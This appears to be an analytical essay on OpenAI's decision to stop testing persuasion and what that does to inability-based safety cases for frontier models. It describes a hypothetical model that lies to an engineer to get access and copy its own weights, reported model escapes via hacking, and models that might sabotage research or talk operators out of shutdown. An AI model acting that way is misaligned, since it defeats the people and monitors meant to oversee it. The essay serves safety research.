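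Self-improvement does no better on measurement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. OpenAI can estimate that, but faster research doesn't hurt anyone by itself. The danger is that new abilities appear faster than people can learn to control them, so the harm would come through some other capability, perhaps one that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI describes the acceleration as "hard-to-track" and its consequences as "hard-to-predict", so it would be difficult to write a test that closely tracks the harm.

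OpenAI could make two decent replies. It can observe the speed of its own research directly, for example by timing how long each new generation of models takes, whereas it can't see how people vote. Losing control of AI might also be so much worse than a bad election that the risk deserves tracking on weaker evidence. But under the framework, severity doesn't make up for poor measurement. If OpenAI makes an exception for self-improvement, the measurable criterion can't be its whole reason for leaving out persuasion.

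## What the change means for claims that a model cannot cause catastrophe

Even if OpenAI had a good reason to stop rating persuasion, the change limits what the company can conclude from its other tests. A developer can conclude from a model's poor results in biology and hacking that the model can't cause a catastrophe only if every catastrophe would require one of the tested abilities. A model that can't do a technical step may still be able to persuade a person to do it, and OpenAI's framework has not required a test of that since April 2025.

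### The inability argument in full

Engineers in dangerous industries set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case, like the one Google requires for models that reach its thresholds. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to AI and explains the main types of argument by asking why a robber won't steal a diamond. He might be in jail or honest, or the head of a security firm might vouch for the diamond's safety. In the simplest case, the inability argument, the robber is an infant who can't walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it.

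For AI, the argument has six premises, which in plain words are:

1. Testers have listed ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe if the model had no restrictions.
2. For each way, the testers have chosen safe substitutes, called proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them couldn't do the real thing.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them.
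4. The extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The testers are good enough at thinking of ways to cause a catastrophe, compared with the people who might misuse the model and with the model itself.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out a version for hacking. It starts with a particular attacker, method and target, such as someone with some technical knowledge but no expertise who uses the model to attack critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges. If the attacker, even with the model's help, does worse on these than a cybersecurity apprentice would, the model hasn't helped enough to matter. Each step also rests on an assumption that needs evidence, such as that the challenges resemble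 real attacks.

They chose the inability argument because it was the simplest and best understood. Developers in 2024 mostly relied on it, whether or not they stated it explicitly.

### The premise that the list is complete

A developer can check most of the premises by running more experiments. The last is harder to check because it concerns strategies the testers didn't think of. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some, so they ask only that testers keep up with likely attackers.

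In their template, Goemans and colleagues make a similar assumption about whole areas of risk. For a full safety case, a developer would have to show that it had covered every major area, such as hacking, CBRN and loss of control, and that the risks are acceptable together as well as individually. Goemans and colleagues leave this to others, and suggest that developers would rely on outside assessments, including by governments. In their conclusion, they call uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for frontier AI safety cases.

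An argument that a model cannot cause catastrophe can easily leave out routes that depend on persuasion. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a model that steals the weights of a more powerful and dangerous AI. The listed strategy is to get into the company's servers over the network, and the proxy task is to spot weaknesses in a login system. A model that fails this task might still get the weights by asking an employee for them. The example was never meant to cover every threat, but a developer who ran only that test couldn't conclude that the model was unable to steal the weights.

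In its beta framework, OpenAI came fairly close to claiming that its categories were complete. It described them as an attempt to find the smallest set of "tripwires" needed for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. A list of tripwires is easier to complete than a list of disasters, because it only has to include at least one ability that each disaster would need. OpenAI still thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

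By this logic, removing persuasion matters only if a model could cause a catastrophe with strong persuasion but without a dangerous level of any ability that OpenAI still tracks.

A developer can also make a list complete by definition. Goemans and colleagues do this by dividing all cyberattacks into familiar and new kinds. The developer tests the model on the familiar kinds. It may be unable to test for the new ones, so it watches for them, revises the safety case if they appear, and keeps a way to take the model offline quickly.

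OpenAI could put persuasion in a similar group of remaining risks that it monitors but doesn't test for. The list would then be complete, but the claim about persuasion would be that OpenAI can react in time, not that the model lacks the ability. The template lists two weaknesses in such a claim: the harm may come faster than the response, and developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a product.

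### An employee who grants access

Suppose a company uses a new model internally as a coding assistant but gives it no access to the server that stores the company's model weights. The model tells an engineer that an urgent job is failing for lack of a permission. The engineer believes this and grants the permission, and the model copies its own weights to a computer that nobody monitors. The copy would still have to do great harm to cause a catastrophe.

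The table shows the premises that an inability argument could use against this story, and where each of OpenAI's frameworks deals with them.

| Premise | Beta framework | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't break into the server | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| The model can't persuade an employee to let it in | Persuasion | No Tracked Category (loses its required test) |
| The copy can't survive and act without human help | Model autonomy | Research Categories only |
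| The copy can't do catastrophic harm | CBRN, cybersecurity, model autonomy | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| No other route matters | Search for "unknown unknowns" | Periodic review of the categories |

The premise about the employee lost less support in practice than the table suggests. OpenAI's sample scorecard included tests on its own staff, but the real scorecards relied on opinion studies, graded replies to Reddit posts and simulated cons. Those tests provide little evidence about whether a model could persuade an engineer with a deadline.

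The importance of each premise also changes over time. To show that the story can't happen, a developer needs only one step that the model definitely can't manage. In 2024 that step was the catastrophic harm at the end. A model that was little help with weapons and bad at hacking wouldn't have been very dangerous even on an unmonitored computer, so it hardly mattered whether it could fool an engineer. But in August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it already treated its leading models as High in biology, so it can no longer rely on that step. It has to show that the model won't get out, or that it wouldn't do harm if it did. OpenAI therefore stopped testing persuasion before the results became more important to this argument.

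Some of the technical thresholds in Version 2 also exclude human help. For example, a model can reach Critical in biology if, with the right equipment, it can make a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention". A model that tricked a laboratory technician into doing the hardest part wouldn't meet that criterion, though the threat would be just as real. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could still take this into account, because it weighs all the evidence. But tests that give a model laboratory software or a vulnerable computer, and nobody to deceive, can't show whether it could have got help by lying.

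### An illustrative sum of risks

A calculation with invented risks shows how much one missing test can matter. Suppose a company accepts at most a 0.1% chance that a model will cause a catastrophe while it is in use, a limit that Clymer and colleagues mention as an example. The company puts the risk at 0.02% for biology, 0.03% for hacking and 0.01% for self-improvement. Let *p* be the risk from routes that rely on persuasion and that the other three figures don't include. The total can't be higher than the sum of the parts:

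total risk ≤ 0.02% + 0.03% + 0.01% + *p* = 0.06% + *p*

| Risk through persuasion (*p*) | Upper limit on the total | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.06% | Yes |
| 0.03% | 0.09% | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.56% | Not shown to be |
| Unknown | None below 100% | Not shown to be |

A company that leaves *p* out of the sum treats it as zero. If the company knows nothing about *p*, it can't put a useful limit on the total, however well it measures the biological risk.

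Persuasion could also mean that the other figures are too low. The 0.03% for hacking may be based on the assumption that an attacker has to find a security hole, but a model that can persuade people to give up their passwords doesn't need one.

Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits like this one because nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. The same problem exists without numbers, though, because finding three risks acceptable doesn't show that the total is acceptable if nobody has examined a fourth. In the 2026 governance framework, for example, OpenAI estimates every listed risk except harmful manipulation, though its examples of manipulation don't involve its own staff.

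This reasoning would not defeat every safety case, even though a critic can always name one more risk, because a developer can dismiss some risks quickly. If a critic demanded a figure for models that write bad recipes, the developer could answer that nobody can explain how the recipes would kill thousands of people. Persuasion is harder to dismiss, because criminals already get into guarded systems by deceiving employees, and the best models have outperformed champion debaters at changing people's opinions.

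An unmeasured risk may still be small. The company could keep *p* low without any persuasion test by relying on a safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve access to the weights.

### Do other tests cover persuasion?

OpenAI can reply that it kept some coverage of social engineering as part of Long-range Autonomy, one of the Research Categories. This reply is stronger than it was in 2025 because OpenAI's leading models are now rated High in a Tracked Category, and a model with that rating needs a report on its safeguards if it also has long-range autonomy.

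The testing is the weak point. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises doubts about whether OpenAI will measure its Research Categories. Yet OpenAI names evaluations of one of those categories, Long-range Autonomy, as the evidence for its claim that a model can't act autonomously. If those evaluations include no people, a low score shows that the model can't finish a long technical job alone, but not that it couldn't have found someone to help.

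Hacking tests could cover part of this. Goemans and colleagues include spear phishing (fake messages written for a particular victim) among the methods a cyber safety case might cover, but the part they work out in detail tests only whether a model can find and use security holes. OpenAI could add a test with human targets to its cybersecurity category without bringing back persuasion as a category. Such a test would cover the case of the engineer, but it would not measure whether a model can sway voters.

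#### Planning and tool use

Another reply is that persuasion isn't enough by itself. The model also has to work out which permission it needs and who can grant it, keep its story consistent while fooling the engineer, and then use the access. OpenAI tests planning and tool use through hacking and AI research tasks, so a model that could do all this should stand out in those tests.

The reply works well for a model like GPT-4o, which often stuck to a failed plan in hacking challenges and so probably couldn't have run a long con on its own, however persuasive it was. But a criminal can do the planning himself and use the model only for the talking. The reply is also weaker for models that plan well, because a planning test can no longer show that they couldn't run a long con.

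A model used inside an AI company may not need to plan much. OpenAI's employees can give internal models access to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to the Chinese outlet IT Home's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A model with that access could learn who works on what by reading employees' messages.

#### Uneven skills

Early evidence suggests that models' social and technical skills don't have to rise together, so tests of hacking and biology may not give enough warning about a persuasive model. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Medium in persuasion but Low in hacking. Deep research was far better than GPT-4o at hacking but slightly worse at tricking another model into saying a codeword. Google DeepMind's 2024 dangerous-capability evaluations also showed uneven skills.

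These models are old now, but a more recent study also gives a reason not to rely on technical tests. Hackenburg and colleagues made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by having a second model choose its replies, which would not have taught it any biology.

However, larger models in the same research were somewhat more persuasive, and the models that beat the debaters in 2026 were strong general models. High technical scores are therefore some reason to suspect that a model is persuasive, but low scores are weak evidence that it isn't.

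#### What a Medium rating could support

Defenders of the 2025 change can also say that OpenAI lost nothing, because a Medium rating for persuasion never supported a strong inability claim. They are right about the rating. Medium meant that a model was about as persuasive as a typical person, and a typical person can fool a busy engineer, so the rating was if anything a reason to think that the model could too.

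Repeated tests could also have shown a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues recommend measuring abilities on a continuous scale, with easier versions of dangerous tasks, so that a developer can see how far a model is from being dangerous. Persuasion suits this approach quite well. If one employee in 200 complied with a harmless test request from one model, and one in 20 did so when its successor made the same request, the company would know that something had changed.

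OpenAI didn't have a measure like that in 2025. It had replaced its persuasion tests after GPT-4o, and it dropped another one with deep research. So it mainly gave up the chance to build a good measure.

### From inability to safeguards

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely first on a model's inability to cause catastrophe, then on control measures, then on evidence that the model is trustworthy. Eventually, developers might have to trust the judgement of other AI systems. Inability arguments can be very strong, but they don't work for very capable models, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument based on several capability limits, but doesn't claim that it would be sufficient or sound, even for near-term systems.

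OpenAI has already had to stop relying on the claim that its models can't cause catastrophe through hacking. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained that the company had introduced safety cases and used several layers of protection. OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment, which means getting a model to act as people intend, so it depends heavily on isolating its models during training. Once employees or customers are using a model, alignment and controls on the wider system become more important.

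Testing what a model is unable to do still matters, because an argument from control measures includes a narrower inability claim, that the model and its users can't get past those measures. If one of the measures is a person, the developer has to show that the model can't persuade that person to let it past.

#### Safeguards that depend on people

Version 2's suggested safeguards include human approval of a model's actions, human review of suspicious requests, and investigators who look into misuse. When a monitor of OpenAI's most advanced models reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

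This is a sensible rule, because a model would have to convince the staff that nothing was wrong, and merely confusing them would achieve nothing. If it did convince them, other safeguards might not help. For example, IT Home reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of being ordered to, but somebody or something has to give the order first.

OpenAI's ideas for testing safeguards could be extended to persuasion quite easily. One is to train a hostile model, or have a person pretend to be one, and check whether monitors detect what it does. Another is to study whether people with the right expertise understand a monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. Testers could combine the two by letting the hostile model explain its dangerous actions to some reviewers while others see only the actions. If the reviewers who saw the explanations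 approved more of the actions, the difference would show how persuasive the explanations were.

Such a test would come closer to meeting OpenAI's criterion that a risk be measurable than any test of political persuasion would. A company knows exactly who reviews its alarms and what happens if those reviewers are wrong, while nobody can know before release which voters will listen to a model. The company can also tell the reviewers about the test afterwards, so nobody is left with a false belief.

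A single test wouldn't be enough, though. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they retire the system. A test run before a model could use Slack is weak evidence of what it might do with access to months of its colleagues' messages.

### When the model is the persuader

A misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer didn't intend, might influence people without arguing with them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that AI companies increasingly use models to help develop and monitor their successors. A model could change a few numbers, hide inconvenient results or steer researchers into unproductive lines of work. The researchers would then draw the wrong conclusion from what looked like their own evidence. A test that measures opinions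 before and after a chat wouldn't detect this kind of influence.

The escapes that OpenAI reported in 2026 were technical. One model hacked into Hugging Face, and in September another got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service. Neither model had to persuade anyone, which is some evidence that hacking is the more urgent concern. But both were in test or training environments, where there may be nobody to persuade. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a case in which an AI agent put pressure on a software maintainer.

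Developers' frameworks deal with this kind of manipulation only indirectly. When Google DeepMind added its manipulation threshold, which covers misuse, it also expanded its rules for misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. A model that talked an operator out of shutting it down would probably fall under those rules.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control cover deception, but mostly as a way of avoiding detection. At the highest tier, monitoring can't reliably detect whether a model is evading human control. If a model persuades a reviewer to approve what it is doing, the reviewer has seen the behavior, so the model hasn't avoided detection.

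Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers have published reports on misalignment risk since 2025. To support a claim that a model can't manipulate staff, such a report would need tests in which the model, with the access it has at work, tries to influence employees or realistic substitutes for them. Evidence that a model rarely lies would support a different claim, that it is trustworthy. That evidence is also valuable, but it gives no protection if the model is hiding its aims or someone has instructed it to lie.

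To keep developers from leaving out such risks, Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that a system is dangerous. Whoever decides on the system's release would read it alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes from the analysis of the crash of an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft. That analysis raised the concern that safety cases can miss important dangers without their assessors noticing. If a risk case were required for OpenAI's models, outsiders could include the deceived engineer even though persuasion isn't one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories.
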